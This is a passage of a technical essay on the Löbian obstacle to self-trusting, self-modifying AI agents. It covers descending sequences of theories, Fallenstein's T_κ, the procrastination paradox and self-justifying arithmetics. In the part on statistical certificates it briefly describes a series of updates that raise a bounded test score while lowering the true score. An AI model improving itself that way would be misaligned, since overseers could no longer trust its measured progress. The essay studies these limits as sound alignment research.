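The other repair replaces the growing stack with a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma supplies, for each act b, a sentence ψ(b) such that T proves

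ψ(b) ↔ (Good(b) ∨ □ψ(b)).

Informally, ψ(b) is "the act b is good, or this sentence is provable". The agent performs b if it proves ψ(b). When the successor has proved ψ(b), the parent knows □ψ(b), so it can derive ψ(b) from the second disjunct without trusting T.

Unfortunately, this also means T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b) for every act b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ψ(b) for every b, good or bad. An agent with this criterion could write 3 and 3 into the register, because it can prove the required sentence without doing any arithmetic.

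The same argument applies to any criterion C(b) that parent and successor share. If the parent uses □C(b) → C(b) to accept the successor's judgement, and T proves this implication for every b, then by Löb's theorem T also proves C(b) for every b, and the criterion excludes nothing. To avoid this, parent and successor need different theories, different criteria, or a notion of proof to which Löb's theorem does not apply.

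Weaver also considers deleting the boxes from whatever the agent proves, so that a proof of □A counts as a proof of A. This is worse. PA proves a version of Gödel's theorem, "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

### Checking each proof, or keeping the verifier

Many people first suggest that the successor hand over its proofs. The parent keeps control of the register, the successor sends it a pair of numbers with a proof, and the parent checks the proof line by line. The parent then has its own proof, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the parent can still gain a lot from a cleverer successor.

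Weaver's general form of this solution is to let the second agent think but not act. Every act must then wait for the parent's approval, and a proof may be too long for the parent to check. The rule that □A permits whatever A permits helps when the parent has a shorter way to show that a proof exists. The successor also can't work where the parent can't supervise it, or react faster than the parent can read.

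Weaver notes that for an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The verifier stays fixed while the agent improves other parts, such as its memory and its search for proofs. Every later version then acts only on proofs in T, so a designer who trusts T has good reason to trust all of these versions.

But the agent itself still cannot prove this. If its rule requires a proof that each modification leads to an acceptable outcome, a faster search routine raises the same problem as a new agent, because the modified agent will act on proofs its predecessor has not seen. The designer has to exempt such changes from the rule, relying on a trust in T that the agent does not share. I find this the most practical reply for a system whose verifier is good enough from the start, but it does not cover improvements to the verifier or agents built from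 scratch on other machines.

A fixed verifier that accepts only improvements also has to reject some of them. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no program that always halts can accept exactly those updates that improve an agent. In their example, the current agent outputs 0 and an improved one would output 1. They construct an update that runs the verifier on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the verifier accepts it and 1 if the verifier rejects it, so the verifier is wrong either way. The result also holds for verifiers that use random numbers and err with probability at most one third.

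This limit is milder than the Löbian obstacle. A verifier that accepts only proved improvements can be safe as long as it is allowed to miss some. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed a related result, Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide non-trivial facts about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. An agent can avoid this problem by choosing its successors from a restricted class of programs that it knows how to verify. The Löbian obstacle remains within such a class, because the parent cannot approve even a successor that uses the same rule and axioms as the parent.

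### Whether the agent should be a theorem prover

Some critics think the difficulty comes from treating an agent's beliefs as the theorems of a formal system. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that soundness is a relation between a logic L and the world it describes, so an agent should hold its belief in L's soundness outside L. An agent that reasons in L already relies on L when it acts, so it can place the same trust in any proof in L, whoever found it.

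A commenter replied that this gives the agent confidence in L, but not in L together with the new belief that L is sound. The post's author answered that the successor doesn't need this belief, since the parent relies only on its proofs in L. That works for a single delegation, but a successor that builds its own successor needs the belief too, and the first parent's confidence in L doesn't cover decisions based on it. Even if we call the belief "metalogical", we still have T+1 trusting T.

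Another objection is that proof offers little advantage in an uncertain world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities for different environments and for the reliability of the agent's memory. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

This seems correct for claims about the outside world. Yudkowsky argued for proof because errors accumulate over many modifications. If each modification has an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand modifications is 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk, and computer chips are deterministic enough for proofs about code to be worth having. But this argument requires that the agent be able to approve its thousandth successor by proof, which the Löbian obstacle prevents.

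Statistical methods can also limit the total risk of a series of modifications. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof required for each modification with a statistical certificate, and accept the modification only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the total risk within a set limit. Unlike a stock of n levels of trust, this risk allowance need never be used up. A total of 1% can be divided into 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, though later modifications would need ever stronger evidence.

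The certificate covers only the objective the tests measure. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on a bounded test and lowers the true score. A statistical approach avoids Löb's theorem, but it needs some other assurance that its tests measure what the designer wants.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer their formalism as a design for an AI. They used first-order logic because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about itself, and acknowledged that real agents would have limited computing power and uncertain beliefs. They argued that someone who cannot solve the simplified problem is unlikely to understand the real one.

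Soares and Fallenstein defend this kind of work with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because one move does not determine the next the way a step in a calculation does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer could search the full tree, but the description showed what a practical program had to approximate.

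The comparison helps only if capable agents will use something like proof when they judge their successors. Soares and Fallenstein think this plausible for the most dangerous decisions, since people already use formal methods for software such as autopilots. They also reported that many of the same obstacles arise in early probabilistic logics, so giving up certainty does not automatically remove them. The first result of Demski and colleagues avoids Löb's theorem for agents that maximise expected utility and choose one act at a time, but it relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

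## Keeping full strength: descending theories and step-limited trust

An agent that starts from T+n can build only n successors in a row, because each theory in its stack trusts only the ones below and the stack has a bottom. A designer might therefore try a stack without a bottom. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be theories that all contain PA, and give each Dₙ uniform reflection for the next one:

□_Dₙ₊₁ φ(ẋ) → φ(x), for every formula φ(x).

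Agent 0 reasons in D₀ and builds agent 1, which reasons in D₁, and so on without end. Each agent can accept whatever its successor proves. The definition is circular because the axioms of D₀ mention D₁, whose axioms mention D₂, and so on. The method behind the diagonal lemma can still define all the theories at once, as it did for T*.

### Why the naive sequence fails

Every Dₙ is inconsistent. To see this, let X be the statement "at least one of the theories Dₙ is consistent", and reason in PA plus X:

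1. By X, there is a k for which Dₖ is consistent.
2. Dₖ proves that Dₖ₊₁ is consistent, since this follows from its reflection axioms.
3. So Dₖ proves X.
4. Dₖ also contains PA. Since Dₖ is consistent, PA plus X is consistent too.

PA plus X proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes X, and since PA is sound, no Dₙ is consistent.

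Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents another explanation, from Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. They used Löb's theorem to prove that all solutions of a circular definition like this one have the same theorems. One solution is to let every Dₙ be T*, the inconsistent theory that trusts itself, so in any solution every Dₙ has the same theorems as T*.

The argument with X uses the reflection axioms only to get consistency, so weakening them to "Dₙ₊₁ is consistent" does not help. But step 2 has to work for an unspecified k, so the argument needs PA to prove, as one general statement, that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. A repair has to keep every instance of this statement true while preventing PA from proving the statement itself.

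### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to do this, which appears in his paper with Yudkowsky on tiling agents. Let Hₙ be PA with the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then □_Hₙ₊₁ φ(ẋ) → φ(x).

ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory) is strong enough for most of mathematics, and few mathematicians suspect it is inconsistent. For any particular n, PA can check the condition by calculation. If ZF is consistent, the check always succeeds, and Hₙ proves the reflection axioms for Hₙ₊₁ outright. But to prove that the check succeeds for every n, PA would have to prove that ZF is consistent, which it cannot do. The argument against the naive sequence therefore fails at step 2.

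The theories still get weaker along the sequence, because Hₙ proves that Hₙ₊₁ is consistent and Hₙ₊₁ does not prove this. But none of them falls below a fixed strength. Each has uniform reflection for a theory that contains PA, so each contains PA+1. Each then has reflection for a theory that contains PA+1, so each contains PA+2, and so on. Even an agent a million generations later can prove Goodstein's theorem.

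The proof that the theories are consistent begins by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose, for example, that the smallest code of a contradiction is 3. The condition in H₃ then fails, so H₃ has the same theorems as PA. That makes H₂ the same as PA+1, H₁ the same as PA+2 and H₀ the same as PA+3. H₀ is therefore a finite stack over PA, and ZF proves that every such stack is consistent. The same argument works in ZF whatever the smallest code is, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then H₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if H₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

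Now suppose that H₀ were inconsistent. ZF could prove this, since the proof of the contradiction can be checked in ZF, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, H₀ is too, and so are all the later theories, because H₀ contains them.

The drawback is that every Hₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The argument is much like the one about X. Let Y be "ZF is consistent, and at least one of the theories Hₙ is 1-consistent", and reason in PA plus Y. Take a 1-consistent Hₖ. Since ZF is consistent, Hₖ passes its check and proves that Hₖ₊₁ is 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory remains consistent when we add a true Π₁ sentence such as "ZF is consistent", so Hₖ plus "ZF is consistent" is consistent, and it proves Y. PA plus Y has again proved its own consistency, so PA refutes Y. But each Hₙ proves that the next theory is 1-consistent,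 so it also proves that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent that reasons in H₀ thus expects a search for a contradiction in ZF to halt eventually. In effect, it believes that the endless sequence is finite but of unknown length. This false belief does limited damage, because a consistent theory that contains PA proves only true Π₁ sentences. But the agent can wrongly expect an event to happen eventually, even one that a computer could recognise at once.

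Łełyk and Walsh credit this device to the logician Albert Visser, who used it before Herreshoff and Yudkowsky. In 1988 he defined a computable sequence of consistent extensions of PA, each of which proves uniform reflection for the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of his construction, theory n drops reflection for the next theory if any number up to n, rather than only n itself, codes a contradiction in ZF. The consistency proof is otherwise the same.

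### What a computable sequence can trust

Logicians study endless sequences for a different reason. The theories that mathematicians actually use seem to line up by strength, with no infinite descents among them, and nobody has a general explanation for this. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved that it could, even if all the theories must be sound. The second half of their theorem, which generalises the argument about X, says that no such sequence exists if PA can prove, in one general statement, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent.

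Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a simple example, based on work with Christiano. Let Fₙ be PA with a single extra axiom:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. The consistency proof for H₀ also works for F₀, and this time the theories are sound, because Fₙ₊₁ is consistent and so the extra axiom of Fₙ is true. Fallenstein notes that the condition need not mention set theory. "If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in F₀" also works, provided that adding consistency statements to PA any finite number of times never leads to a contradiction.

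In exchange for soundness, an agent that reasons in Fₙ can trust only the Π₁ theorems of its successor. This is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world" if a program can check, for each time t, whether the world survives until t.

It is also enough for some agents that collect rewards. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an agent whose expected reward at each time t is a number r(t) between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies this reward by a discount factor γ(t), and the discount factors have a finite sum. It departs from its default act d only if it proves that another act a has at least as large a discounted total. This comparison of infinite sums does not look like a Π₁ sentence, but it is equivalent to one. For all times M and N,

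Σ_{t≤M} γ(t)·r_a(t) + Σ_{t>M} γ(t) ≥ Σ_{t≤N} γ(t)·r_d(t).

The second sum on the left is the most the agent could still earn after time M. If a is worse than d, at some point d has already earned more than a could earn in total, even with full reward from then on. If a program can compute the rewards and the sum of the discount factors, it can detect this, so the claim that it never happens is Π₁.

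The later theories are useful, even though F₀ contains them all, because an agent can approve a successor that uses them. The existence of a stronger theory is not enough reason to reject a weaker one, since that would rule out every sound theory. PA, for example, is weaker than PA plus the consistency of PA. Fallenstein also shows that the loss of strength is small by one measure. The theories' proof-theoretic ordinals never increase along the sequence, and ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they all stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every Fₙ has the same ordinal as PA.

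Trust in more than Π₁ theorems soon runs into a limit. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Their proof has the same shape as the argument about X. Let Z be "some program lists a sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves the next 2-consistent", and reason in PA plus Z:

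1. Call the first theory A and the second B. Let R be "in the sequence that starts with B, each theory proves the next 2-consistent".
2. R has the form "for every n, there is a proof of such and such", so it is a true Π₂ sentence. Since A is 2-consistent, A plus R is consistent.
3. A proves that B is 2-consistent. Together with R, this means that the sequence starting with B satisfies Z.
4. So A plus R is a consistent theory that proves Z, and PA plus Z is therefore consistent.

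By Gödel's theorem, PA plus Z is inconsistent, and Z is false.

In the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, the sequence is possible because PA cannot prove the general statement R. Here it does not matter whether PA can prove R, because R is true and a 2-consistent theory is compatible with any true statement of R's complexity. A 1-consistent theory might not be compatible with R, so the proof fails for 1-consistency. The theorem fails too, as Pakhomov and Walsh show by constructing a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Theory n has an axiom stating that some number p codes a proof of a false Σ₁ sentence in a certain fragment of PA, and that one can repeat Σ₁ reflection p − n times. No such p exists, but the theories are consistent because they prove only that p is larger than 0, larger than 1 and so on, so subtracting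 1 at each step never brings the count to zero.

The theorem about 2-consistency implies that agents with full reflection must have false beliefs. A theory that proves uniform reflection for the next one also proves it 2-consistent. In a computable sequence of such theories, the first therefore cannot be 2-consistent, so it proves a false Σ₂ sentence. The same argument applies to the sequence starting at any later theory, so every theory in the sequence proves a false Σ₂ sentence. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a similar result by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, then the ordinary natural numbers satisfy none of them. Any model of these theories must contain extra elements larger than every ordinary natural number.

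Herreshoff's theories have false Σ₁ theorems, so they are unsound in a simpler way than Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem requires. But no other choice of condition could have made them sound.

### Sequences that no program can list

A designer could not easily use a sequence that no program can list, because the parent has to write down its successor's axioms. But such sequences show whether computability is the obstacle. Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov each asked whether a program with an oracle for the halting problem could list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how each theory refers to the next.

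For 2-consistency, their results are as follows:

| How a theory describes the next one | A sequence exists with a definition that is | No sequence exists with a definition that is |
|---|---|---|
| By a formula that its axioms satisfy | Π₁ | Σ₁ |
| By a formula that picks out the code of a program listing its axioms | Π₂ | Σ₂ |

A program with the halting oracle can decide any Π₁ statement, so the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's question is yes for the first kind of description. Every sequence that such a program can compute has a Σ₂ definition, so the answer is no for the second kind.

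The successful sequences use Visser's device with a harder test. Theory n trusts the next theory only if certain proofs with codes up to n have true conclusions. A computer may be unable to check whether these conclusions are true. If the starting theory is sound, the test always succeeds and every theory in the sequence is sound.

This is consistent with Pakhomov and Walsh's result, even though someone who knows that the test always succeeds can write a program that lists the axioms of every theory in the simplest of these sequences. The theories refer to each other by the harder formula, and at least one of them must be unable to prove that this formula and the program describe the same theory. Otherwise we would have a computable sequence of the kind their result rules out. An agent that inspects its successor's code sees the program, and may be unable to prove that it describes the theory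 the agent trusts.

The positive results also depend on limiting trust to a fixed level. Łełyk and Walsh also prove impossibility results like those in the table for each m above 2. Uniform reflection implies m-consistency for every m, and every arithmetical formula belongs to some level Σₘ, so no arithmetical formula defines an endless sequence of sound theories with full reflection if the theories must trust each other under that definition.

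For a still stronger kind of trust, no infinite descending sequences exist. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories about numbers and sets of numbers, and statements of the form "for every set of numbers, a certain condition holds", where the condition quantifies only over numbers. Theories that are sound for these statements can't form an infinite sequence in which each theory proves that the next is sound for them, whether or not a program can list the sequence. The length of the longest possible descent from a theory is an ordinal, which Pakhomov and Walsh call the theory's reflection rank. For most theories, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. An agent can therefore extend this kind of trust down only a limited sequence of theories, and the proof-theoretic ordinal of its own theory usually measures that limit.

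### Trust for κ more steps

Fallenstein also proposed a construction in which all the agents use one sound theory. T_κ is PA with an extra constant, κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For every formula φ(κ), which may contain κ and other variables, it has the axiom

□_Tκ φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

In words, if T_κ proves something about κ, and κ is not 0, then the same thing holds of κ − 1. The box describes proofs in T_κ itself, including proofs that use these axioms, so T_κ looks at first like another T*. But all its axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for. The proof is by induction:

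- Let κ be 0. Every trust axiom is then true, because the condition κ > 0 fails. The rules of proof preserve truth, so every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is 0.
- Suppose that every theorem of T_κ is true when κ is n, and now let κ be n + 1. If T_κ proves φ(κ), the axiom requires φ(κ − 1), which is φ(n). This is true by assumption. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are all the theorems.

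Any theorem that does not mention κ is therefore true. Löb's theorem causes no problem here, because T_κ does not prove □φ → φ. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives only "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent".

To use this theory, an agent needs a goal that it can divide into time steps, such as keeping the world safe. The agent performs an act only if it proves in T_κ that the world will then be safe for κ steps. Suppose that it considers building a successor S, which will act one step later and follow the same rule in the same theory. The agent can reason as follows:

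1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So assume that κ > 0.
2. S performs an act b only if T_κ proves "if S performs b, the world is safe for κ steps from then on".
3. By the trust axiom, if S performs b, the world is safe for κ − 1 steps from then on.
4. The agent can check directly that the world stays safe during the one step before S acts.
5. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps, so if the agent builds S, the world is safe for κ steps.

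This is what the agent's rule requires, so the agent approves S, a successor with the same theory and the same rule, without working out what S will do. S can approve its own successor in the same way, so the chain can go on forever.

The table shows how the first agent's guarantee depends on later agents if we take κ to be 3.

| Agent | Value of κ at which the first agent's guarantee uses this agent's proof | Steps covered |
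|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | none |

The first agent has no reason to trust agent 3, but it doesn't need one, because its guarantee has run out by then. We can see from outside that the guarantee actually has no limit. "The world is safe for κ steps" is a theorem, so it is true for every number κ, and the world therefore stays safe forever.

The agent cannot generalize from κ to every number. Ordinary logic allows that step when no axiom mentions the constant, but the trust axioms mention κ. T_κ also cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, let alone greater than 10, because all its theorems are true when κ is 0. Nor can it prove that κ is at most 10. From the trust axioms, the agent can conclude only that if κ is at least 10, its successors will keep the world safe for ten steps. This makes it hard for the agent to weigh tradeoffs. For example,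 it might have to decide whether a small sacrifice now is worth a thousand safe steps later, with no idea whether κ is that large.

Adding an axiom such as κ > 1000 doesn't solve the problem. An agent with this axiom reads its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ, so if it wants to rely fully on those proofs, it can pass on only κ > 999. The bound drops by one with each generation, just as the stack of theories above T shrinks by one.

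### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successor too much may also let it put off a task indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody should press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent might reason that its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. If the next version's proofs are reliable, the button gets pressed either way, so the agent need not press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

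*Naturalistic trust among AIs* contains a parable about a theorem whose proof has the same defect. A mathematician's proof cites her advisor's proof, which cites an earlier advisor's proof, and so on back through infinitely many generations. Although each of them has a proof, nobody has actually proved the theorem. In both stories, every step is valid if the next one is, but no step is justified independently.

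In the formal version of the button problem, pressing is the default, and the agent does nothing only if it proves that doing nothing is at least as good. An agent that reasons in T* can prove this, but one that reasons in ZFC presses the button because it cannot infer "my successor will be right" from "my successor will have a proof". Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and they warn that removing the obstacle can easily bring the paradox back.

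Herreshoff's sequence does bring it back. Suppose that agent n reasons in Hₙ and presses the button unless it finds a proof of the sentence Pₙ, "some later agent will press the button". Agent n can argue in Hₙ:

1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or find a proof of Pₙ₊₁ in Hₙ₊₁.
2. If it presses the button, Pₙ is true.
3. If it finds a proof of Pₙ₊₁, then by the reflection axioms Pₙ₊₁ is true, and therefore so is Pₙ.

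So Hₙ proves Pₙ for every n. If the agents search long enough to find these proofs, none of them presses the button, and every Pₙ is false. No contradiction follows, because no agent can prove that all the others will wait. Because of its false belief about ZF, each agent expects the chain of trust to break at some number that codes a contradiction in ZF. The agent with that number would have only PA to reason with, and would have to press the button unless PA itself proved that a later agent would. No such number exists, so every agent keeps waiting.

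The theories Fₙ avoid the paradox because their trust covers only Π₁ theorems. If a computer can check whether any given agent presses, then Pₙ is Σ₁, so agent n cannot rely on its successor's proof of Pₙ.

T_κ also passes the test. An agent reasoning in T_κ about a successor that might wait can use the trust axiom to conclude only that "if κ > 0, some later agent will press the button", and it cannot remove the condition. The agent still won't wait if the goal is restated as "somebody presses the button within κ steps". Its successor's guarantee would cover κ > 0, but if κ is 0, only the agent itself can press the button in time, so it has to press it now.

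An agent of either kind presses the button because it does not trust its successor far enough to wait. Sometimes waiting would be better, for instance if the next version could do the job with fewer resources. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant describes a general trade-off in which we can construct systems that press the button, but they lack a desirable kind of trust in their successors. Another participant found the paradox hard to take seriously intuitively. The paradox depends on an endless supply of successors and a goal without a deadline. If the agents know that one of them will be the last, that one has to press the button, and the others can rely on it. But a designer who wants trust to extend indefinitely is planning for a sequence with no last agent.

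### Replacing κ with an ordinal

T_κ leaves the agent unsure whether its line of trustworthy successors will last beyond the next step. One proposal on LessWrong tried to remove this doubt by making κ an ordinal instead of a natural number. If the agent could verify that κ is at least ω, it would know that the line has no finite limit. If κ were at least ω + 1, the agent would also know that its successor knew this, and if κ were at least ω·2, it would know that all its successors knew it.

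The proposal failed, and its author later added a note saying so. To approve a successor, the agent has to replace κ with κ − 1, so that the successor's guarantee and the agent's own step add up to κ. But ω, the first ordinal after all the natural numbers, has no ordinal just before it, so an agent that doesn't know whether κ is an ordinal like ω cannot take this step. Before the author found the error, a commenter had raised the more general objection that no chain of successors could be infinite if each had a smaller ordinal than the one before.

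The commenter added that ordinals can still help if the designer changes the goal to suit them, and that Fallenstein had formulated such a version. With ordinary T_κ, the agent has to split its goal into single time steps. With ordinals, the goal can be for a task to get done eventually, although the agent may wait a while before choosing a deadline. For example, an agent that starts at ω has not yet committed to a number of steps. When it moves to a smaller ordinal, it has to choose a natural number and then counts down from it.

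## Systems that assert their own consistency or soundness

T_κ and the descending theories leave Löb's proof intact and have the reasoner trust only part of what it proves. The proof assumes enough arithmetic to reason about proofs, a provability formula that satisfies the three derivability conditions, and a claim of the form □φ → φ. Logicians have also built systems that drop one of these assumptions, and several of these systems prove a sentence that looks like a guarantee of their own consistency or soundness.

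Such changes can achieve only so much, because the full soundness schema is inconsistent even without conditions 2 and 3. Richard Montague published the argument in 1963. Let λ be a sentence for which T proves λ ↔ ¬□λ, and suppose that T also has the axiom □λ → λ:

1. If □λ, then λ by the axiom, and therefore ¬□λ.
2. So T proves ¬□λ, which is equivalent to λ.
3. T has now proved λ, so by condition 1 it also proves □λ, which is a contradiction.

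The box can stand for any property of sentences here, as long as the reasoner can prove that each of its theorems has the property. Without condition 2 or 3, a reasoner may be able to prove that it is consistent, but not that everything it proves is true.

### Arithmetic that does not guarantee larger numbers

PA proves that every number has a successor, and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. The logician Dan Willard built systems that do not prove some of these facts but can prove their own consistency. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) calls a set of axioms and a method of deduction "self-justifying" if the axioms are consistent and one of their theorems states that the method derives no contradiction from them.

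The system gets this theorem by taking it as an axiom:

"No proof by this method from these axioms, including this one, ends in 0 = 1."

The axiom refers to itself in the same way as the axioms of T*. Adding it to PA, with ordinary deduction as the method, would make the system inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard found arithmetics weak enough to remain consistent when the axiom is added.

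These arithmetics are built from operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains* explains that multiplication can still be expressed, through division, as a relation between three numbers. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 because 12 divided by 3 is 4, while 11 divided by 3, rounded down, is 3. Such a system can check any equation of this kind, but it does not prove that every two numbers have a product.

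Gödel's proof requires the theory T to show that if a proof exists, then so does a longer proof that the first one is valid. The longer proof has a larger code, and T has to prove that this larger number exists. Multiplication gives large numbers quickly. If we start from 2 and square n times, we get a number with 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits, whereas doubling adds only one digit at a time.

How much growth a system can allow depends on the method of deduction:

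| The system proves that these always exist | It can verify its consistency under |
|---|---|
| none of successors, sums and products | ordinary deduction, with modus ponens |
| successors and sums | semantic tableaux |
| successors, sums and products | neither, for natural systems |

A semantic tableau proves a sentence without modus ponens, by breaking the sentence's negation into parts until every possibility leads to a contradiction. Every theorem has a tableau proof, but it can be enormously longer than a proof that uses modus ponens. These weak systems cannot prove that the longer proofs exist, so they cannot prove condition 2 for tableau provability. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) considers allowing "φ or not φ" as an axiom anywhere in a tableau. This small change restores the effect of modus ponens, and the systems can no longer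 verify their own consistency.

This self-knowledge comes with limits on the reasoner's ordinary thinking. An agent that counts days using a system from the first row of the table cannot prove that every day has a next one. An agent using a system from the second row can prove this, but its guarantee covers only tableau proofs, not conclusions it reaches by chaining earlier results together.

The consistency statement is also less useful in Willard's systems than it would be in PA, where it justifies accepting any Π₁ theorem. For ordinary provability, the sentence λ in Montague's argument is Π₁, so these systems cannot prove every instance of □φ → φ, even with φ restricted to Π₁ sentences. They prove that they will never prove 0 = 1, but this does not justify relying on an unseen proof that a program runs forever.

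### Changing the definition of proof

A designer who wants to keep all of PA can change the provability formula instead. Kreisel's artificial formula, which excludes 0 = 1 by definition, was a crude example. A subtler one comes from J. Barkley Rosser, who used it in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let Rφ be

"some number codes a proof of φ in T, and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ".

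If T is consistent, R holds of exactly the theorems of T. But T can also prove ¬R⊥, its "Rosser consistency". Take ⊥ to be 0 = 1, and let m be the code of a proof that 0 ≠ 1. T can check that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1, so any such proof must have a code larger than m. R does not count such a proof, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller code.

This argument shows only that a refutation of 0 = 1 comes before any proof of it, not that T has no such proof. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that even a very weak arithmetic can prove the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories in this way. U, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", proves its own Rosser consistency and also that its axioms lead to a contradiction.

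By Löb's theorem, R cannot satisfy all three derivability conditions. If T is consistent, R satisfies the first, so condition 2 or condition 3 must fail. Which one fails can depend on how we number the proofs. If condition 2 fails, the reasoner cannot assume that its Rosser-provable sentences are closed under modus ponens.

Feferman's 1960 method changes the description of the axioms but not the rules of proof. The modified list takes the axioms of PA in order and includes each one only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it. If PA is consistent, the modified list contains every axiom of PA. We write □_F φ for "φ has a proof from the modified list".

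PA proves ¬□_F ⊥, because a proof of a contradiction would use finitely many axioms from the list, and the last of these would have failed the test for inclusion. PA also proves of each particular axiom that it passes the test, because PA can prove any finite set of its own axioms consistent. This gives condition 1. Condition 2 holds because the rules of proof are the ordinary ones. Condition 3 has to fail because no calculation can establish in general that an axiom passes the test.

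But PA cannot prove that the modified list contains all of PA's axioms. If it could, it would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. The reasoner can therefore prove the consistency of a theory that is in fact its own, but cannot recognise it as such. It can accept any Π₁ sentence that follows from the modified list, since a false one would make the list inconsistent. But if a helper reports a proof of such a sentence from the ordinary axioms of PA, the reasoner cannot conclude that the sentence also follows from the modified list.

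### Consistency as a series of statements

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) keeps the axioms and the definition of proof but changes how consistency is stated. Let C(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns the single sentence "for every n, C(n)". Artemov argues that David Hilbert, whose programme called for consistency proofs, treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on.

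PA proves each of these statements by calculation, but this alone does not amount to a proof of the series. Artemov requires a selector, which is a primitive recursive function s that turns each n into a PA proof of C(n), and a verification in PA that the selector always works. So PA has to prove

∀n (s(n) codes a proof in PA of C(ṅ)).

For a number n that codes a derivation, the selector builds its proof as follows:

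1. Find a number k that limits the complexity of all the formulas in the derivation.
2. Use Trueₖ, the formula that defines truth up to that complexity, to show line by line that every formula in the derivation is true.
3. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

No single k works for every derivation, so the method does not need the general definition of truth that Tarski's theorem rules out. PA can still prove that the method succeeds for every n.

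Mathematicians accept proofs like this elsewhere. The principle of complete induction says that if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has the property. PA cannot express this for all properties in one sentence, so the textbook proof shows how to derive the principle for any given formula. We still normally say that PA proves complete induction.

Moshe Vardi suggested another example in 2021. The theory T+ω is built from PA by repeatedly adding a statement that the theory so far is consistent. Each derivation in T+ω belongs to an earlier stage, which T+ω proves consistent, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Artemov accepts this as a proof of the consistency of T+ω within T+ω, although T+ω cannot prove the single sentence that no derivation in T+ω ends in a contradiction.

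In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) goes further and argues that the general sentence is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. PA has non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it codes no actual derivation. The general sentence "for every n, C(n)" is therefore false in such a model, even if PA is consistent.

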